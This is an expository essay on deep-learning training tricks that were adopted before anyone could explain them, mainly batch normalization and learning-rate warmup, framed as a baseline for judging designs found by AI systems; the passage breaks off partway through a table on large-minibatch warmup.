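# Unexplained tricks in deep learning as a baseline for judging AI-found designs

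## What counts as a trick, and what would it take to explain one?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers on examples until the program does its task well. The tuning is delicate, and researchers have found many methods, mostly through experiments, that make it faster or more dependable. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice, though they expect this to change. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the experimentation "alchemical".

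A trick, as used here, is a change to a network or its training that people adopt because it improves results, before anyone has a tested explanation of why it works. Such a trick can be simple. Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, rescales the numbers inside a network so that each has an average of zero and a standard spread across a small group of examples. *Normalization Layers*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, implements it in about ten working lines of code, which a student in a first programming course could follow. According to the chapter, researchers still debate batch normalization's exact mechanisms and have no full theoretical explanation.

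### The parts of a training run

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, become the input of the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is low when the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Each step of gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The new parameters are the old ones minus η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate and controls the size of the step. A gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so practitioners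 usually estimate it from a minibatch, a small sample of perhaps a hundred examples, and draw a new one for each step.

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and operations. The training recipe is everything that determines how the network learns: the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the learning-rate schedule, the initialization (the starting weights), the order of the data, and regularization (any measure that makes the network less likely to merely memorize its examples). A trick can change the architecture, as batch normalization does, or the recipe, as starting with a low learning rate and raising it does.

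To test whether a component contributes anything, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or change that component, keep everything else fixed, and compare the results. Dive into Deep Learning does this with LeNet, a small image classifier, on pictures of clothing in ten categories. After ten passes through the data, the network with batch normalization classifies about 88% of unseen pictures correctly, and the network without it about 60%. That comparison alone is misleading because both networks trained at the same peak learning rate, 0.1, and the plain network does better at a higher one, reaching 84 to 87% somewhere between 1 and 3. The textbook therefore repeats the comparison at six rates from 0.03 to 10. The normalized network reaches roughly 85% or better at all of them, a 300-fold range, while the plain network works only within a roughly threefold range. Most of the apparent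 gain in accuracy was therefore a gain in tolerance to the choice of learning rate. An ablation can show this without explaining how batch normalization causes it.

### How large a step can be

Why should a network tolerate one learning rate and not another? For a single parameter the answer takes a few lines of algebra.

Let the loss be f(x) = ½ax², with a greater than zero. Its graph is a bowl with the bottom at x = 0, and a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as x moves. The slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent replaces x with

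x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

Every step multiplies x by the same number, 1 − ηa, and after t steps x equals its starting value times (1 − ηa)ᵗ. It shrinks toward the bottom only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means η < 2/a. With a = 10 the limit is 0.2. Starting from x = 1:

| Learning rate η | Multiplier 1 − 10η | x after one, two and three steps | Outcome |
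|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | converges from one side |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | overshoots, but converges |
| 0.20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | bounces forever |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | diverges |

Overshooting the minimum is harmless by itself. At a learning rate of 0.15, each step crosses the minimum and lands half as far from it on the other side. At 0.25, each step lands one and a half times as far away, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is longer and the loss grows by a factor of 2.25 with each step.

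A real network has many parameters, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Along each of its eigenvectors, a quadratic loss behaves exactly like the one-parameter bowl, with the matching eigenvalue in place of a. The most curved direction therefore limits the learning rate for all of them. Its curvature, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, is called the sharpness, and the stability threshold for plain gradient descent is 2 divided by the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 converges, but at 0.11 the run diverges along the steep direction while still converging along the flat one.

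A learning rate far below the threshold would be safe but slow. A similar bowl in Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* has curvatures of 4 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. Cutting the distance to the minimum to 1% of its starting value takes 228 steps at a rate of 0.1, 47 at 0.476, and 113 at 0.49, and at 0.5 the distance never shrinks that far. The best rate is just below the threshold. A trick that lowers the sharpness raises the threshold and permits longer steps, which is one way a trick could help training.

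The textbook rule is less reliable for neural networks, whose loss has a more complicated shape than a simple bowl. According to *Self-Stabilization* (2022), many practitioners choose a learning rate using the descent lemma, which guarantees that the loss falls as long as the rate η stays below 2 divided by the largest sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on full-dataset gradients, the sharpness climbed to 2/η and then hovered there or slightly above. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches. On a quadratic, the same settings would have diverged. *Dive into Deep Learning* reproduces the effect with a 25-parameter network. At a learning rate of 0.4, the critical sharpness is 5, and every random start ends with a sharpness between 4.99 and 5.01.

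Researchers can explain half of this. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the parameters swing more and more widely along the steepest direction. Because the loss is not exactly quadratic, this swinging pushes them toward flatter regions, so the sharpness settles. It is less clear why the sharpness climbs in the first place. Simon and colleagues report proofs for simplified linear networks but no quantitative explanation that suits realistic ones. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) states two conditions for the climb, though they don't explain its cause: the sharpness must start below the level at which it would stabilize, and the effective learning rate must leave it room to grow.

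For plain gradient descent on the full dataset, the limit on the learning rate is 2 divided by the sharpness. With momentum, where each step includes a fraction β of the previous one, the limit becomes 2(1 + β) divided by the sharpness. Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients, has its own threshold for a correspondingly rescaled sharpness. With minibatches, the sharpness stops rising earlier, and the smaller the batch, the earlier it stops.

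### Five levels of understanding

"Explained" is evidently too coarse a word for a phenomenon with one half accounted for. Five levels do better.

| Level | What people have | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | They can state what the method does | A baker can read a sourdough recipe aloud |
| Replicated | Others get the gain too | The neighbours' loaves also rise |
| Bounded | They know where it fails | Everyone knows the dough stalls in a cold kitchen |
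| Explained | A causal account has survived tests | Yeast gives off gas that lifts the dough; kill the yeast and the loaf stays flat |
| Derivable | Theory gives the right setting in advance | An electrician calculates the current and picks the fuse before switching on |

Nguyen uses a similar but shorter list (reproducibility, predictability, explainability) and relays a distinction between two kinds of replication. Researchers can rerun a method and get statistically similar numbers, or they can vary the set-up and reach the same conclusion. Deep learning does comparatively well on the first kind because researchers can copy code and data, though different implementations of the same algorithm can still perform quite differently. The second kind is harder, and rankings of methods often change when someone widens the experiment. It also matters more for a trick, because a gain that appears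 only in its inventors' network is of little use to anyone else.

A trick can meet one level without meeting the level below it. Batch normalization is readable but not fully explained. People also know one of its limits precisely. In a fully connected layer with a minibatch of one example, every number equals its own average, so the layer gives the same output whatever the input. Knowing this did not settle why the method helps at ordinary batch sizes.

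A method can be explained and still not be derivable, as with the stability threshold. The algebra explains why too long a step overshoots, but using the threshold requires the sharpness, which has to be measured because it changes during training by amounts that no theory predicts. Cohen and colleagues trained one image classifier with vanishingly small steps and saw its sharpness rise from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. A threshold calculated at the start of that run would have been off by a factor of about 350 by the time the sharpness peaked.

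Researchers can also predict a result before they can explain it. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler's and Ohm's laws began as regularities in measurements, which physicists explained later. Scaling laws in deep learning are similar. They are power-law curves that relate a network's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. They predict loss well, but nobody can yet derive their exponents from first principles in realistic settings. Nguyen adds that such predictions usually hold only in closely related settings. A fitted curve of this kind doesn't meet the table's definition of derivability, because the predicted number doesn't come from a theory.

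The choice of learning rate comes closest to the top level. With the usual way of scaling a network, the best learning rate drops as the layers get wider. A theory of very wide networks gives rules for scaling the initialization and the learning rate with width so that the best value stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the same setting on a large one. But the learning rate can be derived only in part, because the theory supplies just the dependence on width, and the base value still comes from a search on the small model. Simon and colleagues also note that the theory, which strictly concerns infinite width, does not fully explain how well the transfer works in practice.

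### The recipe and the trained network

People often confuse this question with the question of what a network has learned once training is over. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Although anyone can inspect all of these weights, they say nobody can explain how the network decides that a picture shows a cat, except by describing the arithmetic.

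They attribute the difference to compressibility. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but no comparably short list exists for Go, and networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are hard to compress below roughly 100,000 free parameters. Much of what such a network contains is detail about the world that can't be summarized briefly. The code that trains the network is short because it contains only the procedure for learning that detail.

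Lillicrap and Kording conclude from this that people understand networks best through the rules that produce them, and they write of the code itself that "we undeniably understand these lines". That claim is safe at the first of the five levels but doubtful at the fourth. They do have a point about usefulness, since someone who can read a recipe can vary it and apply it to new problems, which a bare set of weights doesn't allow. But people can do all of that with batch normalization without a settled account of why it works. I think Simon and colleagues explain the difficulty better by attributing it to complexity. Every weight, gradient and activation can be measured, but the interaction of so many parts prevents prediction.

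The same paper distinguishes the "learning mechanics" it proposes, a theory of training, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the features and circuits inside finished networks. It compares the first to physics and the second to biology. Each can help the other, because training produces the circuits. But someone could know exactly why a low initial learning rate keeps training from diverging and still have no idea how the resulting network recognizes a cat. Here, explaining a trick means explaining why a design trains well, not how the resulting network works.

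### The comparison with AI-found designs

AI systems now produce architectures and training recipes too. An AI-found design is one that an AI system has proposed and selected, with people setting at most the goal and the test. A legibility demand is a requirement that people understand a design to some stated level before using it or building on it.

The worry behind such demands extends beyond deep learning. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares AI-generated scientific theories to the moves of a chess engine, which people trust because the engine wins. Scientists who trusted theories only because they worked could no longer argue about them, extend them or tell when they fail. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), however, raises the possibility that some discoveries in physics rest on mathematics that an AI cannot explain to humans, in which case trying to understand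 them might only slow progress. It still favors explanation, because unexplained predictions are harder to supervise, falsify and trust.

People who train neural networks have long trusted methods without understanding why they work, though both papers treat such trust as something that AI might bring about. People kept batch normalization because their networks trained better with it, just as they trust a chess engine because it wins.

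If human tricks were readable and replicated, but little more, when people adopted them, then requiring an explanation before using AI-found designs would set a higher standard than researchers have set for themselves. The higher standard might still be right. Researchers may have been lucky, or their tricks may have done harm that nobody tallied. An AI system might also produce designs faster than people can find their limits, or designs that nobody can read. But anyone who wants the higher standard needs a reason why the two cases differ, and how strong that reason must be depends on what people knew about each trick when they adopted it.

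## Why does batch normalization work, and what was wrong with its first explanation?

The title of the paper that introduced batch normalization included an explanation of why the method works. Most of the field accepted that explanation for about three years. Experiments then contradicted it, but the method remained as effective as before.

### The algorithm

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, defined an operation that treats each activation in a layer separately. A minibatch of m examples gives the activation m values, x₁ to xₘ, and the operation takes four steps:

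1. Compute the average, μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m.
2. Compute the variance, σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m.
3. Normalize each value, x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε). The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.
4. Scale and shift the result, yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β. The network learns γ and β along with its weights.

If an activation has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 across a minibatch of four examples, its mean is 5. The differences from the mean are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Batch normalization divides the differences by √5, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It then multiplies each result by a learned γ and adds a learned β. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. With γ = √5 and β = 5, it outputs the original values, so the network can undo the normalization where that helps.

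The output for one example depends on the other examples in the minibatch. An 8 grouped with 2, 4 and 6 becomes 1.34, but an 8 grouped with 10, 12 and 14 becomes −1.34. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this randomness acted as regularization, so they could weaken or remove dropout, an older method that randomly switches off activations during training. After training, the layer uses fixed averages collected over many minibatches, so the same input always gives the same output.

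The gradient has to take the normalization into account. If it doesn't, the optimizer can raise a constant that the layer adds to every value, and the normalization then subtracts that constant again. The loss doesn't change, and the optimizer keeps raising the constant indefinitely. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up this way in early experiments, so they computed the gradient through μ and σ as well.

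### The results and the argument of 2015

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on ImageNet with a variant of Inception, a leading image classifier of the time.

| Network | Initial learning rate | Training steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
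| The same at a higher rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 14 times fewer training steps, comes from the third row. For that run Ioffe and Szegedy also removed dropout, cut the penalty on large weights to a fifth, lowered the learning rate six times faster, shuffled the data more thoroughly and distorted the training pictures less. Batch normalization alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. But the higher learning rate depended on batch normalization, because when they trained the original network at a rate of 0.0075, its parameters grew until they overflowed. Six normalized networks voting together had a top-5 error of 4.82% on the test set, which is the share of pictures whose right label was missing from their five best guesses. That was lower than both the previous record of 4.94% and the estimated error of human raters.

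Ioffe and Szegedy based their explanation on covariate shift, a term from statistics for a change in the distribution of a learning system's inputs. They extended the idea to parts of a network. If a network is split in two, a gradient step on the second half is the same step that a stand-alone network would take if the first half's outputs were its data. Networks train better when their data keep the same distribution, but the first half changes at every step, so the distribution of its outputs keeps changing and the second half must keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in distribution internal covariate shift, and argued that batch normalization reduces it by holding the mean and variance of each activation fixed.

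Half a network is exactly equivalent to a stand-alone one, but it was only a conjecture that the drift does enough harm to matter and that removing it produces the gain. For direct evidence, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with and without batch normalization, and plotted how the distribution of one typical activation changed over 50,000 steps. The distribution drifted in the plain network and stayed steady in the normalized one, which was also more accurate. Stability and accuracy were therefore correlated, but nobody had changed one while holding the other fixed.

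The same paper mentions other effects, including that the scale of a layer's weights no longer affects the gradients it passes back. Ioffe and Szegedy left the precise effect on gradients for further study. Several later explanations grew out of those remarks, but the shift became the popular explanation. A year later, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and offers another method for removing it.

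Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), used internal covariate shift as their first example of speculation presented as explanation. They objected that the explanation's key terms were too vague for it to be true or false. Ioffe and Szegedy had described reducing changes in a distribution without saying how to measure those changes. Suppose the batch from above, 2, 4, 6, 8, changes to 3, 5, 7, 9. The average rises by 1 and the variance stays at 5. If the batch instead changes to 1, 4, 6, 9, the average stays at 5 and the variance rises to 8.5. Which shift is larger depends on the measure, so a claim to have reduced "the shift" means little without specifying one.

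Lipton and Steinhardt also complained that the term "covariate shift" was being used loosely. In statistics, it means the special case in which the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The looser use had become so common that a Google Scholar search for the term listed the batch normalization paper first.

### The refutation

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, chose measures to test the explanation, and it failed on each of them. They trained VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. With batch normalization, the network trained much faster and classified 83% of unseen pictures correctly, against 80% without it. But their plots of the activations during training showed that the distributions drifted by nearly the same amount in both networks.

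They then put the instability back on purpose. After each normalization layer, they multiplied every activation by a random factor, usually a little above 1, and added or subtracted a random amount of up to about half a standard deviation. They drew new noise distributions at every training step. An activation of −1.34 might become −1.21 at one step (1.2 × −1.34 + 0.4) and −1.71 at the next (1.05 × −1.34 − 0.3). The noisy network's activations were less stable than those of the network without normalization, but it still trained much better than that network and almost exactly as well as the ordinary normalized one.

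The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. So instability can do harm, and batch normalization might make a network better at tolerating it. But the experiment rules out the 2015 claim that the method works by keeping the distributions stable.

The average and variance may have been the wrong things to measure. The underlying worry was that each layer has to readjust when the layers before it change, and Santurkar and colleagues based a second definition of internal covariate shift on this. They compute G, the gradient for one layer's weights, at the start of a training step. They then update all the earlier layers, leave this layer and the later ones as they were, and compute the gradient again on the same minibatch, which gives G′. They define the internal covariate shift as the length of the difference between G and G′.

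For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₂w₁x, with both weights and the input equal to 1, a desired output of 2, and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for w₂ is (w₂w₁x − 2)·w₁x = −1, and the gradient for w₁ is also −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, w₁ moves to 1.5. Recomputing the gradient for w₂ with the new w₁ gives (1.5 − 2) × 1.5 = −0.75. G is the old gradient, −1, which the update to w₂ still uses, and G′ is the new one, −0.75, so the shift is 0.25.

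If the explanation were right, batch normalization should bring G and G′ closer together. In the VGG networks it left the shift about the same or made it larger. The increase was clearest in 25-layer networks without nonlinear functions, which Santurkar and colleagues trained on artificial data with full-dataset gradients to rule out nonlinearity and minibatch noise as causes. The network without batch normalization had almost no shift throughout training, while the network with it had nearly uncorrelated G and G′ and reached a far lower loss. Part of the increase may arise because the earlier layers of a faster-learning network move further at each step, but batch normalization still cannot have succeeded by reducing the shift in networks where it made the shift larger.

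Experiments with other ways of normalizing support the same conclusion. Santurkar and colleagues subtracted the average as usual but divided by a different measure of size, such as one based on absolute values or on the largest value. The resulting distributions shifted more than those of an unnormalized network, but all these variants trained about as well as batch normalization, and in the linear networks the one based on absolute values did better. Santurkar and colleagues remarked that the success of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

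### A smoother loss

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother, rather than by reducing internal covariate shift. Smoother here means that both the loss and its gradient change less over a given distance. When the gradient changes less, curvature is lower, which raises the stability threshold for the learning rate.

To test this, they stopped at points throughout training and moved different distances along the gradient, from half to four times the usual step. Without normalization, the loss varied widely along these lines, especially early in training. The gradient also changed far more than it did with normalization, by a factor approaching 100.

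They also proved why a single normalization layer has this effect. Let g₁ to gₘ be the gradients of the loss with respect to one activation, one for each example in the minibatch. Adding a normalization layer, with γ and β held fixed and the rest of the network unchanged, gives new gradients whose squared length is at most

(γ²/σ²) × [ (g₁² + … + gₘ²) − (g₁ + … + gₘ)²/m − (g₁x̂₁ + … + gₘx̂ₘ)²/m ].

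One of the two subtracted terms is the part of the gradient that pushes all m values up or down together. Such a push has no effect on the loss because the normalization subtracts the average. The other term is the part that stretches the values apart or squeezes them together, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that change.

Suppose a batch has values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their gradients are 1, 2, 2 and 3, with a squared length of 18. The part shared equally by all four gradients contributes 8²/4 = 16, and the part proportional to each value's deviation from the mean contributes 1.8. Batch normalization removes both parts, leaving 0.2, and multiplies the remainder by γ² divided by the variance. With γ = 1 and a variance of 5, the squared length falls from 18 to 0.04. I chose similar gradients for this example, and the reduction would be smaller with more varied ones.

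If an activation's standard deviation σ is smaller than γ, the theorem's factor γ²/σ² is above 1 and can make gradients larger, though Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice. The theorem also covers only one layer at one moment. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2018) adds that the analysis of curvature covers only one direction of the loss landscape, and that smoothing can improve gradient descent by at most a constant factor.

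The direction of causation is also unclear. If the sharpness rises to the stability limit, as in the full-dataset runs of Cohen and colleagues, then it depends partly on the chosen learning rate, so it can't be a fixed property of the network that explains which rates the network tolerates. This doesn't contradict the findings of Santurkar and colleagues, who trained VGG on minibatches, where the sharpness stops rising earlier, but it does make "smoothness" a less simple cause than it first appears.

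One of Santurkar and colleagues' supporting results, a lemma, was false. It stated that batch normalization gives a better starting point because the nearest optimal weights lie closer to the initial ones. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) refuted it with one neuron, two weights and three data points. The neuron starts at (1, 3), which is optimal without normalization, so its distance to the nearest optimum is zero. By the lemma, the distance must also be zero with normalization, but the normalized neuron's loss still slopes at (1, 3), so its optimum lies elsewhere. The original proof had assumed that weights that are optimal without normalization stay optimal with it. The 2025 paper's title overstates the result, which shows only that the lemma does not hold in general. Normalization might still help initialization in many networks. The mistake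 stood for almost seven years in a paper meant to correct an untested explanation, but the measurements of smoothness and the bound above do not depend on the lemma.

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, extends the smoothing account from one layer to many. Normalizing an activation divides any small change in it by its standard deviation. With a variance of 5, that shrinks the change by a factor of 2.24. Ten such layers in a row would shrink it by a factor of about 3,100 if nothing else amplified it. Than proves that the smoothing grows exponentially with the number of normalization layers under suitable conditions, mainly that the activations vary a lot before normalization. From this, Than derives faster training and better accuracy on unseen data. When the variance is below 1, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies changes instead. The proofs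 cover fully connected feedforward networks and give only bounds on what normalization can do, so they don't establish how much of the gain in a given network comes from this effect.

### Larger learning rates

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, tested whether the method helps when it isn't used to raise the learning rate. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, it trained at an initial learning rate of 0.1 and finished in 165 passes through the data. Without it, the rate had to be lowered to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes and gave a worse result. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, it did no better than the plain one. At 0.003, its accuracy was between its results at 0.0001 and 0.1.

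This is the cleanest of the experiments because it separates the method from how people use it. The LeNet ablation in Dive into Deep Learning supported the same conclusion.

To find out why networks without batch normalization need such small learning rates, Bjorck and colleagues examined single updates that made the loss explode. They found that activations grew from layer to layer until those in late layers were orders of magnitude larger than those in early ones. Batch normalization resets the scale at every layer, so growth in one layer cannot compound in the next. This implies that the reset must happen at every training step, and high learning rates did stop working when the researchers updated μ and σ only on every other minibatch.

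They also found that, before training, the network without normalization assigned nearly every picture to the same arbitrary class. Almost all examples in a minibatch therefore gave gradients that lowered that class's score. The term (g₁ + … + gₘ)²/m in the bound of Santurkar and colleagues removes exactly this shared part of the gradients, so the two accounts describe the same effect here.

If much of the trouble lies there, normalizing only the last layer should help a great deal. When Bjorck and colleagues tried this, the network tolerated learning rates up to 0.03 and reached 90.1% accuracy, about two thirds of the improvement from normalizing every layer. Theoretical work by Karakida and others, which Than summarizes, likewise found that normalizing the last layer removes extreme sharpness, while normalizing earlier layers does not. These results are hard to reconcile with any explanation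 in which every normalization layer contributes equally.

Bjorck and colleagues' work is less clear about the remaining third. Their network was also a residual network, in which each layer's output is added to its input, and normalization affects such networks differently from other networks.

### Length and direction

Multiplying all the weights that feed an activation by 10 turns the batch 2, 4, 6, 8 into 20, 40, 60, 80. The average is now 50 and the standard deviation 22.4, so normalization still returns −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The output is unchanged, but the gradient for the weights is a tenth as large. Ioffe and Szegedy stated both facts in 2015, and people now call this property scale invariance. A step of fixed size is also a much smaller change relative to the larger weights.

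With batch normalization, only the direction of a weight vector affects the output. If the vector is ten times as long, a step at the same learning rate η is a tenth as long, so it turns the vector through about a hundredth of the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore η divided by the squared length of the weight vector.

Each gradient step also makes the weight vector longer. Scaling the weights up or down doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem a step perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it. If the learning rate is too high, the weights grow quickly and the effective rate falls. A normalized network therefore partly corrects a poor choice of learning rate, and the other accounts do not predict this. Li and Arora showed that batch normalization even permits a learning rate that grows exponentially, as Potgieter,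 Mouton and Davel (2025) note in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*. In an ordinary network such a rate would soon pass the stability threshold, but here the growing weights can offset it.

Scale invariance is exact only if the scaling factor is positive, normalization immediately follows the weights, and no ε is added to the variance, as *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) explains. Real implementations include ε. With ε = 0.00001, the effect is negligible at a variance of 5. But if the weights shrank by a factor of 1,000, the variance would fall to 0.000005, and the outputs would be 58% of their usual size.

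Kohler and colleagues built an account of the method's speed on the same property. They write the weights that the unit effectively uses as

w̃ = γ · w / √(wᵀSw),

where S is the covariance matrix of the inputs and the denominator is the standard deviation of the unit's output. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction through w and the length through γ, as two separate problems. For a single unit that separates two classes, with bell-shaped inputs, they proved that all the points where the gradient vanishes lie on one line. So there is one right direction to find, and after that only a length.

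With ordinary gradient descent on this problem, the error shrinks roughly like one divided by a power of the number of steps. With the split and a step size that adapts to the weights, it shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step. If the first kind of error were 1/t after t steps, it would take 1,000 steps to reach a thousandth and a million to reach a millionth. An error that falls by 10% per step would take 66 and 132 steps. This gain is larger than any constant-factor speedup, which is the most that Kohler and colleagues think smoothing can deliver.

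If this account is right, other methods that separate length from direction should help too. Weight normalization separates them without using data statistics, and experiments have found a similar speed-up. But the proofs assume normally distributed inputs, and for the simplest problem, fitting a straight line, the separation gives no better convergence rate than ordinary gradient descent. The proofs also leave out the randomness of minibatches, which seems to matter for accuracy on unseen data.

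### Accuracy on unseen data

Most of this work explains why normalized networks train faster. It is less clear why they also do better on new examples. Bjorck and colleagues argue that a higher learning rate makes the steps noisier, and that this noise moves training away from narrow valleys of the loss, where networks tend to generalize poorly. In their runs with a low learning rate, the gap between training and test accuracy widened, which supports the link between learning rate and generalization. The claim about narrow valleys comes from other researchers' work.

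Potgieter and colleagues trained a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. Both versions fit the training images almost perfectly, but the normalized one reached 86.0% test accuracy and the plain one 79.4%. They found that the number of inactive units did not explain the difference, but that images of the same class formed tidier clusters in the normalized networks. However, each network used its own best learning rate, 0.001 with normalization and 0.0001 without, so the comparison can't separate the effect of normalization from that of the larger steps it allows. Tidier clusters may also be a sign of good generalization rather than its cause. Potgieter and colleagues say there is no consensus on the mechanism, though the optimization view is dominant.

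### The old explanation in 2026

Textbooks and research papers still use the discredited explanation. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, teaches that without batch normalization later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target", and that keeping the distribution stable allows higher learning rates. According to the preface, an AI model wrote the book from AI-written online course notes. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, presents batch normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. Research papers commonly justify using batch normalization in the same way. *SMFD-UNet* (2026), on sharpening blurred faces, states that batch normalization "solves internal covariate shift", and *Stellar Density Classification and Regression for CSST Multi-color Imaging Using Deep Learning* (2026) gives reducing the shift as a reason for using it.

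In *Building a Neural Network from Scratch*, Jia (2026) recommends batch normalization because it can reduce "the covariance shift" (a slip for covariate), and reports that adding it improved accuracy dramatically, to about 51.5%. Jia compared this with a network that used dropout and reached 45.6%. In the same table, a network with neither technique reached 51.4% after training at the same learning rate of 0.0001 for the same number of passes. That network also used weight decay, a mild pull of the weights toward zero, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of batch normalization. But it looks consistent with Bjorck and colleagues' finding that batch normalization adds almost nothing at a matched low learning rate.

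Other recent texts are more careful. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) lists the practical benefits, such as larger learning rates and faster convergence. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives both explanations, calls them complementary, and adds that smoothing is easier to test. Calling them complementary overstates the support for the older explanation, which failed when people tested it.

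These few texts can't show how common the error is, but they suggest that it survives because ordinary use doesn't expose it. Someone who believes the internal covariate shift explanation puts the batch normalization layer in the same place as someone who doesn't, and gets the same result.

### Batch normalization on the five levels

| Level | 2015 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
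| Replicated | By its inventors, on two datasets | Yes, across the field | Yes |
| Bounded | Barely: it needs more than one example per minibatch | In part: small minibatches give unreliable averages | In large part |
| Explained | Claimed but not tested | First account refuted, successors partly tested | For learning rates, largely; for unseen data, no |
| Derivable | No | Only in simplified problems | Only in simplified problems |

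By 2018 the batch normalization paper had more than 6,000 citations, and most deep networks used the method by default. When people adopted it, the method was readable and had been replicated, and some of its limits were known, but its explanation was wrong. Practitioners learned more about its limits mostly by using it and running into failures.

The entry for "explained" in 2026 is the most debatable. The claim that batch normalization helps mainly by permitting larger training steps has survived a direct test, and so has the claim that it must rescale the activations at every step to permit them. Smoothing, controlled activations and scale invariance each describe part of how this happens, and these explanations overlap more than the disagreements between their proponents suggest. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes in a large modern network.

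We are further from being able to derive batch normalization from theory. Bjorck and colleagues found by training a 110-layer network that a single normalization layer at the end brought two thirds of the benefit, which nobody had predicted from theory.

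## Why does training go better when the learning rate starts small?

Batch normalization raises the learning rate that a network tolerates by changing the network. Learning-rate warmup pursues the same goal through the schedule alone. Training begins with small steps and works up to large ones. In the usual linear form, the learning rate at step t of the warmup is

η_t = η_init + (η_target − η_init) × t / T,

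where T is the number of warmup steps and η_init is usually zero. With a target of 0.1 and T = 1,000, the rate is 0.001 at step 10, 0.05 at step 500 and 0.1 at step 1,000. After that it stays constant or declines.

### From workaround to default

Warmup entered modern deep learning as a workaround for one network. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier at a learning rate of 0.01 until its training error fell below 80%, which took about 400 steps, and then switched to 0.1. According to a footnote, the network reached similar accuracy when it started at 0.1, but needed several passes through the data before it began to learn. About three months later, in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), the same group used warmup again in its experiments on small images, but noted that the redesigned layers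 did not need it.

The case for warmup became much stronger when Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, cut the training time of an ImageNet classifier from 29 hours to one. They spread the work over 256 processors and used minibatches of 8,192 pictures instead of 256. One large step then replaced 32 small ones, so they multiplied the learning rate by 32, from 0.1 to 3.2. The two are nearly equivalent if the gradient hardly changes over those 32 small steps. Early in training it changes a lot, so they introduced a gradual warmup for that period.

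| Minibatch | Warmup | Error on unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | Constant: 0.1 for five passes through the data, then 3.2 | 25.88% |
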